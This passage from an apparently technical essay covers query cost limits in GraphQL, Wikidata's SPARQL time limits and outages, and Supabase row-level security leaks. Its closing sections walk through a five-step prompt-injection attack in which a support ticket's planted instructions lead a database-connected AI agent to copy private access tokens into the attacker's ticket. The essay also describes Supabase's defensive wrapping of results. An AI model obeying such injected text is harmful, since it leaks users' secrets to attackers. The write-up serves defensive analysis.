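| a single object | w + inner | w + inner |
| a list of up to l objects | w + l × inner | l × (w + inner) |

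The costs of neighbouring fields add up, so 100 aliased copies of a field cost 100 times as much as one. The two list formulas differ because one resolver call can fetch a whole list, but each item is a separate object in the response.

Here is a slightly shortened version of the researchers' example, which looks up a topic on GitHub, two related topics and two of the users who have starred it:

```
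query {
  topic(name: "graphql") {
    relatedTopics(first: 2) { name }
    stargazers(last: 2) {
      edges {
        node { name }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The calculation starts from the innermost fields:

| Part of the query | Resolve complexity | Type complexity |
|---|---|---|
| `relatedTopics` | 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 | 2 × (1 + 0) = 2 |
| `edges`, with a `node` in each | 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 |
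| `stargazers`, including `edges` | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| `topic`, including everything | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 | 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 |

The query can therefore cause at most 6 counted resolver calls and return at most 8 objects. For the million-comment query, the same rules give a type complexity of 1,020,202, which is slightly more than the earlier total because it includes the connection objects and the user. The resolve complexity is only 20,203 because the server can fetch each issue's 100 comments as one list. A service that limited only resolver calls could badly underestimate the size of this response.

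Cha and colleagues proved, by induction on the structure of the query, that neither measure is lower than the true value for the response if the two assumptions about lists hold. The true value can be lower when a list is shorter than its limit, or when the caller requests the same field twice and the server merges the copies. The calculation goes through the query once, so its running time depends on the length of the query, not the size of the response.

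GraphQL is limited enough that a query's cost can be estimated from its text. The query fixes the shape of its response, so only the lengths of the lists are unknown. The cost of a SQL query is hard to predict from its text because databases routinely reorder the steps to run it faster.

The guarantee covers objects and resolver calls but not time. With equal weights, a slow search counts the same as a quick lookup, so developers have to assign higher weights to slow fields. Type complexity also doesn't count the work done by a mutation that changes a lot of data but returns one object. And the method's assumptions can be false. When the researchers configured it for Yelp, they found two review fields that ignored the caller's limit, which Yelp confirmed was a bug.

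### Testing the bound, and a flaw at GitHub

The researchers generated random queries and sent them to GitHub and Yelp between April 2019 and March 2020, collecting 5,000 responses from each. No response exceeded its upper bound. The bounds were fairly close for GitHub and much looser for Yelp:

| Share of queries overestimated by less than 50% | GitHub | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve complexity | 92.2% | 66.7% |
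| Type complexity | 84.0% | 30.1% |

The median query took 3 milliseconds to analyse on a 2017 laptop. GitHub's schema was 22,071 lines long, and its configuration took 50 lines. The researchers tested random queries, which differ from the ones people write, and sent only those with an estimated complexity of 1,000 or less to avoid burdening the two services. The bounds were already looser for the larger queries in this range, because real data rarely fills several levels of nested lists.

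Three open-source libraries did worse on the same GitHub queries. One couldn't read arguments such as `first: 5`, so the researchers had to set the size of every paginated list to GitHub's maximum of 100. That library's median overestimate was 634%, compared with 19% for the new method. The other two libraries counted any list without paging as a single object, and their estimates were too low for about 64% of queries.

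GitHub's own estimate had the same weakness, handling connections properly but not lists without paging. The researchers wrote a query that took exponentially growing work to answer. GitHub underestimated its cost, accepted it and ran it until it hit a time limit. The researchers reported the flaw, and GitHub confirmed and fixed it. The time limit had kept the risk to GitHub small, but a service that relied on the estimate alone would have had no protection against such a query.

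### Safe estimates and accurate ones

A server that limits queries by their upper bound will refuse some harmless ones. A caller might ask for up to 100 programming languages in a repository that uses five, and the bound has to assume 100. In *Learning GraphQL Query Costs*, Mavroudeas, Baudart and colleagues (2021) tried instead to predict the actual cost from past queries. They collected more than 100,000 responses from GitHub and 30,000 from Yelp, again to random queries, and trained a model on three descriptions of each query: a count of how often each field appeared, a numerical encoding of the query's structure, and six summary figures, including the 2020 upper bound.

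| Average error in type complexity | Upper bound | Learned estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 31.5 | 8.2 |
| Yelp | 14,180.5 | 60.7 |

Yelp's average response had a complexity of 1,301, and the upper bound was too high by more than ten times that amount. A service that used this bound to refuse queries would reject many it could easily handle.

But the learned estimate can be too low. When the team simulated a service that gave each query a fixed budget, up to 6% of the GitHub queries and 15% of the Yelp queries it accepted went over. The worst overruns were 80% for GitHub and slightly more than 100% for Yelp. The team also simulated malicious queries by raising the upper bound while leaving the rest of the description unchanged. The learned estimate barely changed at first, rose steeply once the upper bound became huge, and then levelled off, because this type of model extrapolates poorly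 beyond its training data. A service would also have to retrain the model as its data changed.

For a public API, an upper bound is the better basis for refusing queries, because a low average error gives little protection against someone looking for queries whose cost the model underestimates. Accurate costs are more useful for deducting from a caller's allowance, but the server can do that after running the query, when it can measure the response instead of predicting it.

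Shopify uses both estimated and actual query costs. It refuses any query with an estimated cost above 1,000 points. For other queries, the app must have enough points left to cover the estimate, and Shopify refunds the difference between the estimated and actual cost after the query runs. Yelp's system in 2020 was weaker because a caller with very little allowance left could still run a query that cost far more than what remained.

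### GitHub's limits today

GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API* describes two separate calculations, one of which is a node limit that applies to each query. A caller must give every connection, which is a list of items called nodes, a `first` or `last` value between 1 and 100, and the whole query may request at most 500,000 nodes. The million-comment query requests 1,010,100, so GitHub refuses it.

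The other calculation produces points, and most users can use 5,000 an hour. GitHub counts the requests needed to fill every connection, assuming full lists, and divides by 100. The million-comment query needs 1 request for the repositories, 100 for the issues and 10,000 for the comments. That makes 10,101 requests, or 101 points, about 2% of the hourly limit. Without the node limit, a user could run the query 49 times an hour and request almost 50 million nodes.

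One way to bring the query under the limit is to request only 48 comments per issue, which gives 100 + 10,000 + 480,000 = 490,100 nodes. The score stays at 101 points because the size of the innermost list doesn't affect it. The caller can also request 10 repositories at a time, which comes to 101,010 nodes and 10 points per query. Ten of these queries return the same million comments for about the same number of points. The node limit therefore splits the work into pieces that GitHub can refuse or delay individually, but it doesn't reduce the total a caller can fetch.

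GitHub also has shorter-term limits, including 100 simultaneous requests and 60 seconds of processor time per minute for GraphQL. Another limit, 2,000 points per minute, uses a different kind of point. Each query counts as 1 and each request with a mutation as 5, regardless of size.

GitHub has had to supplement its formulas with limits on running queries. It stops any request that takes more than 10 seconds, and *Including timeouts in primary rate limits* (2025) announced that such requests would also count against the caller's hourly allowance. Six weeks later, *GraphQL API resource limits* (2025) introduced a cap on the resources that one query can consume while it runs. A query that reaches the cap returns partial results and an error. GitHub hasn't published the cap, but its documentation warns that a query for thousands of objects may reach it, even though the node limit is 500,000.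 The node count gives every object the same weight, so 1,000 short labels count the same as 1,000 objects that are slow to assemble.

The node limit also stops queries that would have returned very little. A user of gh-dash, a program that shows GitHub activity in a terminal, reported in *[BUG] GraphQL* that GitHub had refused a query for up to 506,650 nodes. The query apparently concerned a repository with only 246 issues and pull requests (proposed code changes). gh-dash was requesting comments, review threads and other details for every pull request, and GitHub's estimate assumed that every list was full. One workaround was to show only five pull requests at a time.

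### Cost limits in GraphQL servers

IBM included its researchers' method in a commercial product, API Connect, and published a draft standard, the *GraphQL Cost Directives Specification*, for recording costs in the schema. Developers mark an expensive field with `@cost` and describe the length of a list with `@listSize`. Several widely available servers and routers now use these directives. (A router accepts GraphQL queries and passes parts of them to the services that hold the data.) Apollo GraphQL's *Demand Control* describes one of these routers. Hive Router added cost limits in June 2026, according to The Guild's *Demand Control in Hive Router* (2026).

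These products use different default sizes for unannotated lists. ChilliCream's server assumes 50 items, and the example in WunderGraph's *Cost Control* uses 10. Hive Router's default is 0, according to The Guild's *Demand Control*, so the router multiplies the cost of everything inside an unannotated list by zero. An operator who keeps this default and forgets an annotation will get the same kind of underestimate that Cha and colleagues found at GitHub. The Guild's sample configurations set the default to 10.

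ChilliCream's server calculates both of the 2020 measures, under the names field cost and type cost, and rejects queries with a field cost above 1,000 or a type cost above 10,000. Its documentation gives the example of a query for 50 products, with 50 reviews of each and the author of every review. The type cost of 7,652 is within the limit, but the field cost of 5,611 is too high, so the server rejects the query. Aliases don't get around these limits, but a caller can still do so by sending several independent operations in one HTTP request, because the server checks each one separately. ChilliCream plans to add the costs together but has given no date.

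To choose a limit, The Guild suggests recording query costs without refusing any queries, then setting the maximum at the 99th percentile. Some services have only recently added more basic protection. Canvas, a platform for schools and universities, returned lists of unlimited length by default until May 2025, according to Instructure's *GraphQL API Change Log*. It now returns 20 items by default and up to 100 on request. A caller that relied on the old behaviour gets a shorter list without an error.

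### Refusals that callers can act on

When a server refuses a query, the caller needs to know whether to wait or to change the query. *GROUP BY cardinality can make a shopifyqlQuery date range unqueryable* describes how a developer called Luke ran into this problem in August 2026 with ShopifyQL, a language for querying shop statistics through Shopify's GraphQL API. A query that counted visits by day and landing page failed even for a single day, and the error message said to retry later. Luke lost a day trying shorter date ranges and concluded that the query had exceeded the cost limit.

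Shopify's logs showed that the query had passed the cost check and run, but the result was too large to send back. The query worked once it was restricted to product pages, which cut the result to 133 rows. Shopify replaced the message with a separate error, `RESPONSE_TOO_LARGE`, so that callers know to request less data. Before the change, the developer's program had waited 30, 60 and then 120 seconds for each failing query and still received the same refusal.

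A refusal should also include the query's cost and the limit, so that the caller can work out how much to cut. GitHub's message to the gh-dash user had both numbers. A developer in *Graphql admin api rate limits* quoted a Shopify refusal that also had both, for a query that cost 1,040 points against a limit of 1,000. The refusal also pointed to bulk operations, Shopify's separate method for fetching large amounts of data.

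GraphQL's *Query complexity limits* advises services to report the calculated cost but not to reveal precise limits. That makes little sense when the limits are in the public documentation, as GitHub's and Shopify's are. Even when they aren't, an attacker can find a fixed limit by sending queries of different sizes, and an honest caller has to do the same.

The total cost doesn't show the caller which part of the query to change. Shopify returns the cost of each field if the caller sends a special header. ChilliCream's server accepts a header that makes it return a query's cost without running the query, so the caller can check a revised version first. In ChilliCream's own example, reducing the page size of the outer list works better than reducing that of the nested lists, although ChilliCream recommends the latter. Cutting the products from 50 to 10 lowers the field cost from 5,611 to 1,131,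 while cutting the reviews from 50 to 10 per product lowers it to 1,611. Cutting the outer list also makes it easier to fetch the rest, because the caller only has to keep one position in the list of products instead of one in each product's reviews.

Hive Router can also return a partial response instead of refusing the whole query. It skips any service whose share of the query exceeds the cost limit, and adds an error with the service's name, the estimated cost and the limit.

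GitHub's refusal of the million-comment query would include the two totals. A caller that can rewrite its query could do more with a message like this:

```
{
  "code": "QUERY_TOO_LARGE",
  "requestedNodes": 1010100,
  "maxNodes": 500000,
  "largestList": "repositories.issues.comments",
  "retryUnchanged": false,
  "suggestion": "Request 10 repositories at a time."
}
```

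## Time limits on Wikidata's public query service

GitHub can estimate a query's size from its text because GraphQL restricts what a caller can ask. Wikidata, a free database of facts that volunteers edit, accepts queries in a much more powerful language and relies mainly on stopping those that take too long. The Wikimedia Foundation, which also runs Wikipedia, launched the Wikidata Query Service (WDQS) in 2015, and anyone can use it without an account. The data are public and callers can't change them through the service, so it doesn't need the kind of permission checks that failed at HackerOne and GitLab. However, everyone who sends a query shares the service's processors.

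### A search of unknown depth

The query service holds its facts as triples, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. As MediaWiki's *Wikidata Query Service/User Manual* explains, the triple `wd:Q30 wdt:P36 wd:Q61` records that the United States (Q30) has the capital (P36) Washington, D.C. (Q61). SPARQL is the standard query language for data in this form. A caller writes triples with variables in some of the positions, and the database finds the values that fit. This query finds airports in the United States:

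```
SELECT ?airport ?airportLabel WHERE {
  ?airport wdt:P31/wdt:P279* wd:Q1248784 .
  ?airport wdt:P17 wd:Q30 .
  SERVICE wikibase:label { bd:serviceParam wikibase:language "en" . }
}
```

Names that start with a question mark are variables. The second pattern requires the item's country (P17) to be the United States, and the `SERVICE` line adds English names. In the first pattern, P31 means "instance of", P279 means "subclass of", and Q1248784 is the class of airports. The asterisk means "any number of steps, including none", so the query also finds an item that Wikidata lists only as an international airport, if a chain of subclass links connects that class to airports.

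GraphQL has no equivalent of the asterisk, for the same reason that it can't return "all ancestors". The text of the SPARQL query doesn't show how many subclasses there are or how many items belong to them, so Cha and colleagues' method would have no list sizes to multiply. If the caller replaces the airport class with a much broader one, the query stays the same length but could take thousands of times as much work.

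### Stopping a query after 60 seconds

The service therefore limits the time that queries take. According to the manual, four limits apply:

| Limit | Applies to |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds of running time | each query |
| 60 seconds of processing time per minute | each client |
| 30 failed queries per minute | each client |
| 5 queries at once | each IP address |

The service defines a client as a combination of an IP address and a user agent, the text a program sends to identify itself. A client can use its minute for one very slow query, five parallel queries of 12 seconds each, or 600 queries of a tenth of a second each. If it exceeds a limit, it receives error code 429 and should wait for the time given in the `Retry-After` header. The service can temporarily ban clients that ignore these errors and completely block those that break its rules on user agents.

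A server can enforce a deadline without guessing how long a query's lists will be. GitHub refused gh-dash's query because the lists it requested might have been full, whereas a deadline would have let the query run and finish quickly. But a query that needs 61 seconds uses 60 seconds of the server's time and then fails, and the caller may well send it again. The outcome also depends on how busy the server is, so a query that takes 40 seconds at a quiet time may fail an hour later, and the error doesn't show how close it came to finishing.

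Some databases return the results they have found so far when a query runs out of time. OpenLink Software, which makes the Virtuoso database, recommends this "anytime" mode for public SPARQL services but considers it unsuitable for applications, which expect complete answers. For a count query, for example, a partial result is a number that is too low.

Wikimedia has also had trouble enforcing its time limit. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Ensure WDQS service can not be DoSed by a single query*, an early entry in the public task tracker, engineers set out to enforce time and memory limits on every query, and closed the task with the comment "Seems to be fine now." But in a later discussion, Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS*, staff said they could not reliably kill a query in Blazegraph, the database behind the service, because its command for doing so often doesn't work. The database and several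 layers of servers in front of it each have their own timeout. Some of these may restart whenever data arrives, so a query that keeps sending results can run well past 60 seconds. Staff declined a proposal to kill overdue queries automatically because they planned to replace Blazegraph.

Callers can't always recognise a timeout. Blazegraph sometimes sends results before it has finished computing, so a response can start with a success code and then break off. Staff thought the only reliable way to detect a timeout was to examine the response body.

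The public service still limits queries to 60 seconds, although some users need more time. A request on Wikimedia Phabricator proposed a limit of about five minutes for logged-in users whom the Wikidata community trusts, partly for queries that count things across large wikis.

### Queries that slowed down editing

The limits seem to have worked well in the service's early years. TU Dresden's *Wikidata SPARQL Logs* covers four weeks in February and March 2018, when the service answered 82.2 million queries, or about 34 a second. Only 25,667 timed out, roughly 1 in 3,200. Programs already sent almost all the traffic, and the dataset labels only about 1% of the successful queries "organic", meaning they probably came from people.

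By 2026 the service was having about one incident a week that affected its reliability targets, according to Wikidata's *New Database Back End for WDQS*. These incidents also affected people who never used the query service. Volunteers edit Wikidata's main database, and an updater program copies each change to the query service, usually within seconds or minutes. When queries overload the service, the copy falls behind. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error* explains that if the delay stays above 10 minutes, Wikidata slows down editing bots. Delays that began on 25 March 2026 made bots' edits fail for days.

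During an overload on 10 November 2025, engineers found no obvious abuse with their usual tools. They searched the query logs and banned a generically named client that seemed to send only malformed queries. The load had already fallen by then, so they couldn't tell whether the ban had helped (Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025)).

A worse outage began on 7 May 2026. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) describes how scrapers, programs that collect data in bulk, overloaded Blazegraph until many other users' queries timed out. The service then throttled the updater like any other client, rejecting its changes with 429 errors, so the copy fell further behind and Wikidata began to throttle requests to its main site.

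On Friday, 8 May, engineers took the affected data centre out of use so that it could catch up, and limited the most aggressive clients. They had picked these clients from a sample of 1 in 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites, and the sample had missed one scraper. The outage continued over the weekend. On Monday they found the scraper in the query service's own logs and limited it too, and timeouts returned to normal. They planned to exempt the updater from throttling, and eventually to move throttling from the overloaded database to a gateway in front of it.

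The deadline and the client budgets did not prevent this outage. A budget works only if the service can recognise a client, and Wikimedia's slides on bot traffic describe crawlers that fake their identities and get around rate limits. A scraper that spreads its queries over 100 IP addresses is allowed 100 minutes of processing time every minute.

### Dividing the graph

The database was also outgrowing its software, which has had no maintenance since Amazon acquired it in 2018. By 2025 the database held more than 16 billion triples and was gaining a billion a year. According to Wikidata's *SPARQL query service/WDQS graph split*, rebuilding it from a saved copy took one to two months, sometimes longer because the process could crash and have to restart. Queries were getting slower and timing out more often.

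On 9 May 2025 Wikimedia divided the data between two services, one for scholarly articles and one for everything else. Lubiana, Rasberry and Mietchen, in *The Wikidata Query Service Split and its Impact on the Scholarly Graph*, give their sizes:

| | Items | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| Main graph | 77 million | 8.4 billion |
| Scholarly graph | 45 million | 8.7 billion |

A query that needs both graphs now has to use federation, in which one SPARQL service calls another while answering. The caller has to know which graph holds each fact and mark that part of the query. Even looking up one article's type needs both graphs, because the article is in the scholarly graph and the English name of its type is in the main one. The sorting rules can also be surprising. Wikimedia's list of 49 scholarly types includes "Bachelor of Literature" along with theses and conference posters.

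The change was especially hard on Scholia, a website that builds pages about researchers and their work from Wikidata queries. Its volunteers found rewriting all of its more than 350 queries for the two graphs too complex, so they turned to QLever, a newer database that can hold the whole graph. Wikimedia kept an undivided version of its own service running for a while, but switched it off on 20 January 2026. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Decommission WDQS full graph endpoint (wdqs2009)* (2025), the team wanted the hardware for its move away from Blazegraph.

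Lubiana and colleagues point out that programs using Wikidata's REST interface needed no changes. Operators can rearrange the data behind a fixed endpoint, but Wikidata's SPARQL users had written hundreds of queries that assumed all the data were in one place. GraphQL would have avoided much of this problem because its resolvers can fetch a field from wherever it is stored.

Wikimedia saw the split as a way to gain time. In 2026 its engineers recommended QLever as the permanent replacement after it loaded the entire dataset and met or beat their performance targets on a limited set of test queries.

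### Other public endpoints and AI crawlers

Many universities and research institutes run public SPARQL endpoints with far fewer staff than Wikimedia. *SpEnD* (2016) used search engines to find such endpoints and compared them with Datahub, a widely used catalogue. It then sent each one a simple query every 10 minutes for a month. Many of the catalogue's entries were obsolete and no longer answered. The study counted an endpoint as offline only if it answered none of the roughly 4,300 queries, so its offline count is a minimum and a poor guide to how dependable the other endpoints were.

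More recent studies mostly measure what endpoints can do. *A Framework to Assess Knowledge Graphs Accountability* (2023) queried 336 known endpoints at three times in June 2023 to allow for temporary failures. Only 26 returned any of the information it sought about their data, such as the publisher or the licence. The other 310 may have been down or may not have published it. *Eat your own KR* (2025) found that more than 60% of endpoints supported most of the current SPARQL standard, and that federation was the least supported feature. Users of Wikidata's divided graph now depend on federation, although Wikimedia runs both halves and supports federation between them.

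Federation across different organisations has become harder. *Did AI Crawlers Kill SPARQL Federation?* (2026) reports on Comunica, a program that splits a query into small requests, sends them to several endpoints and combines the results. Three of its example queries had stopped working, though nothing relevant in its code had changed. The endpoints involved, including those of Wikidata, the protein database UniProt and DBpedia (which extracts facts from Wikipedia), refused further requests after receiving 30 to 116 within a second. UniProt's refusal specified a 10-second wait, but Wikidata's gave no waiting time, even though its manual tells clients to look for one.

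The paper suggests that the operators introduced or tightened these limits because of crawlers collecting data for AI models, but it reports tests of only three queries and notes that the operators haven't confirmed the cause. Its title claims more than this evidence supports. Wikimedia's engineers described the clients in the May outage only as scrapers, so it is unclear whether AI companies were responsible.

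Heavy scraper traffic also reaches much smaller sites. SemLab's *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* describes a US site that uses Wikibase, the software behind Wikidata. Only 15% of its traffic came from bots that identified themselves. More than half of requests came from Brazil, apparently from a large scraping operation posing as ordinary browsers. SemLab tried to ban the addresses by hand but couldn't keep up, so it turned to Cloudflare, a commercial service that filters traffic.

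### Why Wikidata can stay open

Wikidata can accept queries from strangers largely because its data are public, so a badly written query can waste a minute of processor time but can't expose a secret. The queries also run on a copy, so an overload delays edits without damaging the original data. Most users can put up with an occasional timeout, and those who need more can download the data every week and run their own service. Running a separate service has become harder, though. In January 2026 the operator of one such copy complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that rate limits were stopping it from keeping up with new edits, and that Wikimedia had not answered several emails.

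A company can reproduce some of these conditions. It can give an agent a read-only account on a copy of its database and set a deadline for each query. Because it knows who its users are, it can also set budgets that they can't escape by changing IP address. But most company databases contain customer records, salaries or prices that only certain people may see, and a deadline doesn't protect this data, because a query for one customer's address finishes in milliseconds. A shop could safely open its public product catalogue in this way, but not its table of orders.

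## Row-level rules at Supabase, for browsers and for agents

Wikidata's data are public, but Supabase, a database hosting company, lets browsers send flexible queries to tables that hold private data. Supabase runs Postgres, an open-source SQL database, and relies on its built-in row-level security, which checks permissions for each row. Thousands of apps have left these checks off or set them up wrongly, and AI agents can cause leaks even where the checks are set up correctly.

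### A web interface made from tables

In most web apps the browser calls server code that developers have written, and that code queries the database. Supabase lets developers skip the server code. According to Supabase's *Data REST API*, it generates a web interface from the database's schema, and the browser can use this directly. Once a developer has created a table called `orders` and opened it to this interface, the browser can send requests like this one:

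```
GET /rest/v1/orders?select=id,total&status=eq.unshipped
```

Here `select` names the columns and `eq` means "equals". *Hacking Thousands of Misconfigured Supabase Instances* (Hassan, 2025) lists many other filters, including comparisons, pattern matching, full-text search, and combinations with "and", "or" and "not". A caller can also nest related tables to any depth. Supabase turns each request into a single SQL statement. The caller has much of the freedom of a general query interface, even though the addresses look like REST endpoints.

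The app's browser code contains a key that identifies the project. Supabase intends this key to be public, and anyone can copy it from the page. A visitor can therefore edit the request above to ask for every column of every order, and only the database's own rules can prevent the database from returning them.

Supabase runs each request under a Postgres role. Visitors who haven't logged in have the role `anon`, and logged-in users have the role `authenticated`. A third role, `service_role`, is for the company's own server code and is exempt from row policies. Postgres first checks whether the role has a grant, which is permission to perform an operation on the table, and then applies the table's row policies.

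### One policy, whatever the query

Suppose a shop has these four orders, with first names in place of the long user IDs that Supabase generates:

| id | customer_id | total | status | fraud_score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ana | 40 | shipped | 3 |
| 2 | ben | 95 | unshipped | 81 |
| 3 | ana | 120 | unshipped | 12 |
| 4 | cleo | 160 | unshipped | 5 |

The developer turns on row-level security and adds a policy, adapted here from an example in Supabase's *Row Level Security*:

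```
alter table orders enable row level security;

create policy "Customers can read their own orders"
on orders for select
to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = customer_id );
```

The policy covers only reading (`for select`) and only logged-in users. The function `auth.uid()` returns the user ID from the token that the browser received at login. Postgres in effect adds the last line of the policy to the `WHERE` clause of every query that reads the table. When Ana asks for unshipped orders, it runs something like this:

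```
SELECT * FROM orders
WHERE status = 'unshipped'
  AND customer_id = 'ana';
```

Ana can rewrite the first condition but not the second:

| Ana's request | Orders it would match without the policy | Orders Ana gets |
|---|---|---|
| `select=*` | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| `status=eq.unshipped` | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| `customer_id=neq.ana` (not Ana's) | 2, 4 | none |
| `or=(customer_id.eq.ben,total.gt.50)` | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
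| `order=total.desc&limit=1` (largest) | 4 | 3 |

HackerOne's service leaked data through an "or" filter like the one in the fourth request. Here the "or" only joins Ana's own conditions, and the policy's condition still has to hold. In the fifth request, Postgres removes the hidden rows before sorting, so Ana can't work out Cleo's total from its position in a list. The policy belongs to the table, so it also applies if Ana reaches the orders through a related table.

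A logged-out visitor gets no rows because the policy covers only logged-in users. Even if it covered everyone, the visitor would still get no rows, because `auth.uid()` would be empty and SQL never treats an empty value as equal to anything. HackerOne's checklist rule failed because its code treated two empty values as equal.

Changes need their own policies. A policy for updates can check the row before and after the change, so that Ana can't transfer an order to Ben's account. When a policy hides a row, a request to read or delete it matches no rows and produces no error. Supabase therefore advises developers to test a forbidden deletion by checking afterwards that the row is still there.

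### Columns, views and exempt functions

Row policies don't hide columns, so when Ana reads order 3 with `select=*`, she also gets its fraud score. Postgres's column privileges could hide it, but Supabase's *Column Level Security* calls them an advanced feature and doesn't recommend them for most users. Similarly, a policy that lets customers update their own orders, for example to correct an address, also lets them change the total unless the developer restricts that column.

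Views, which are saved queries that callers can read like tables, can also bypass row rules. By default a view runs with its creator's privileges, and on Supabase the creator is usually exempt from those rules. A developer who protects `orders` and then creates a view of it called `order_summary` may therefore expose every order.

Policies also become harder to write when access depends on other tables. Suppose users can share shopping lists. The policy on `lists` checks the members table to see who may read a list, and the policy on the members table checks `lists` to see who owns it. Each check triggers the other, and Postgres stops with an infinite recursion error. The standard fix is a function that looks up memberships without applying the row rules. If the developer exposes this function through the web API, outsiders can call it with its creator's privileges.

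### Lovable's exposed databases

Lovable builds websites from plain-language descriptions, so its customers may never see the SQL that protects their data. These sites often query a Supabase database directly from the browser.

On 20 March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's rival Replit, edited a request that Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into websites, sent to its database. The database returned the whole `users` table, with about 500 email addresses. According to Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer and a colleague then looked for the same flaw elsewhere. They took a list of sites from Lovable's showcase, whose own database also lacked row rules. Their script opened each site's homepage, recorded its requests to outside services, and repeated them with the query changed to select everything.

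The script found 303 endpoints with inadequate rules in 170 of the 1,645 projects (10.3%). The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and API keys. The script didn't log in or look beyond homepages, so it probably missed many exposed tables. Palmer doesn't explain how the script separated leaks from data meant to be public. Some of the listed endpoints were functions that returned keys, and functions need their own permission checks.

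Some projects had no row-level security, and others had set it up incorrectly. Palmer warns in *CVE-2025-48757* against the policy `using (true)`, which allows access to every row. Lovable added a security scan in April 2025, but it checked only whether a policy existed, so `using (true)` would pass.

Palmer tested Linkable again in May. The row rules now seemed to work for logged-in users, but a request without the login token ran as `anon` and could read everything. Palmer could also insert a record with `payment_status` set to "paid", which avoided the site's $2 fee.

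The US government's vulnerability database marks the flaw as disputed (NVD, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, 2025). Lovable argues that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app. Supabase (2026) takes a similar position on apps that run on its platform, which is reasonable because a database host can't know which rows an app should publish. The argument is much less convincing from Lovable, whose software generated the apps for people who might not be able to read the code. Lovable could have kept every table private until a customer asked to open it.

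### Leaks in 2026

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had the same problem in January 2026. Its founder said AI had written all the code. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, the site had no row policies, so its public key gave anyone full access to the database. Wiz could read 1.5 million agents' login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages.

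Moltbook needed four rounds of fixes. After the first two, Wiz could no longer read the sensitive tables it had reported, but it could still edit any post. An attacker could have used the same flaw to plant instructions for the agents that read the site. After Moltbook blocked the edits, Wiz found another exposed table, with 29,631 email addresses, through the generated GraphQL interface.

In September 2026 the security company UpGuard reported that it could read 16,326 Supabase databases without credentials, more than half of which contained personal data. Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, reports that UpGuard blamed apps built by AI coding agents. UpGuard had checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase, or about 18 for each exposed database, according to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, which advertises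 a scanner for such leaks. UpGuard requested only a table named `users` from each site, so it may have missed leaks in other tables.

In November 2026, Ganglani's *Lovable AI Data Leak* reported on a study of 159,041 Lovable apps. About 4,000 (2.5%) leaked private data, including passport scans and more than 200,000 private messages. That is below Palmer's 10.3%, but the two studies chose their apps differently and may have counted leaks differently, so the gap doesn't show how much Lovable has improved.

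Missing row rules are a form of broken access control. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined apps that people had built mainly by instructing an AI. Broken access control was the largest class of vulnerability, and it affected 64% of the apps.

### Safer defaults at Supabase

Supabase now turns on row-level security by default for tables that developers create in its dashboard. Tables created with SQL, which an AI tool might use, don't get this automatically, but developers can switch on a setting that covers them. Supabase also emails project owners about unprotected tables.

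A bigger change followed in April 2026. New tables are now unreachable through the web interface until someone explicitly grants access. Previously, Supabase gave all three roles permission to read, add, change and delete rows in every new table. Supabase (2026) explains that when it launched, a person reviewed each schema change and turned on the row rules, but now agents and scripts also create tables, often without human review. The new default applied to new projects from 30 May and to existing projects from 30 October. Tables that already existed kept their grants, so the change didn't close existing leaks.

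The new error message includes the missing grant statement so an agent can fix the problem itself. In Supabase's example, the suggested statement lets `anon` read the table. If an agent runs it on a table without row-level security, the error disappears and anyone on the internet can read the table.

### A support ticket with instructions for the agent

In July 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated a leak from a database that did have row-level security. It used Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, connected to Supabase's MCP server. Among the server's tools is `execute_sql`, which runs any SQL statement it receives. As Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, recounts, the agent had the `service_role` and was therefore exempt from the row rules. The attack had five steps:

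1. The attacker files an ordinary support ticket whose text includes instructions for an AI agent.
2. A developer asks the agent to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent queries the table of tickets, and the attacker's text enters the model's context with the results.
4. The model follows the instructions. It reads a private table of access tokens and adds the contents to the attacker's ticket as a new message.
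5. The attacker opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the data it reads as if it were its user's instruction. The row rules couldn't have stopped the first and last steps, because customers need to write and read their own tickets. They could have stopped the fourth step, but the agent's role was exempt from them.

Willison calls the combination behind such attacks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Most such attacks rely on a user connecting several MCP servers, but Supabase's server provided all three by itself. A read-only connection would have stopped the agent from sending data out through the database.

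Programmers long ago solved a similar-looking problem, SQL injection, in which someone types SQL into a form and the program pastes it directly into a database command. The program can prevent this by escaping the text, which marks it as data. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) explains that escaping works because an SQL parser follows exact rules. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data as clearly, so it may treat part of the ticket as an instruction no matter how the program marks the text.

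### Supabase's reply

In its response, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (16 September 2025), Supabase accepted that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards can leak data, and attributed the risk to language models with tools in general. It denied that the MCP server bypasses row-level security, but acknowledged that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in the demonstration. The rules were still in force there, but they didn't apply to the agent's role. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

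Supabase had already tried to make the model ignore injected commands. Its server wrapped query results in a warning not to follow any instructions they contained, and its engineers tested this on weaker models, which are easier to fool. They also experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous text. The company concluded that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it".

Supabase's main advice was to connect agents to a development database or an anonymised copy, never directly to production data. In the same reply, it noted that many people who build apps with AI have no separate development database. It also recommended that users approve each tool call by hand, but warned that they will tire of this and that part of a call may be off the screen.

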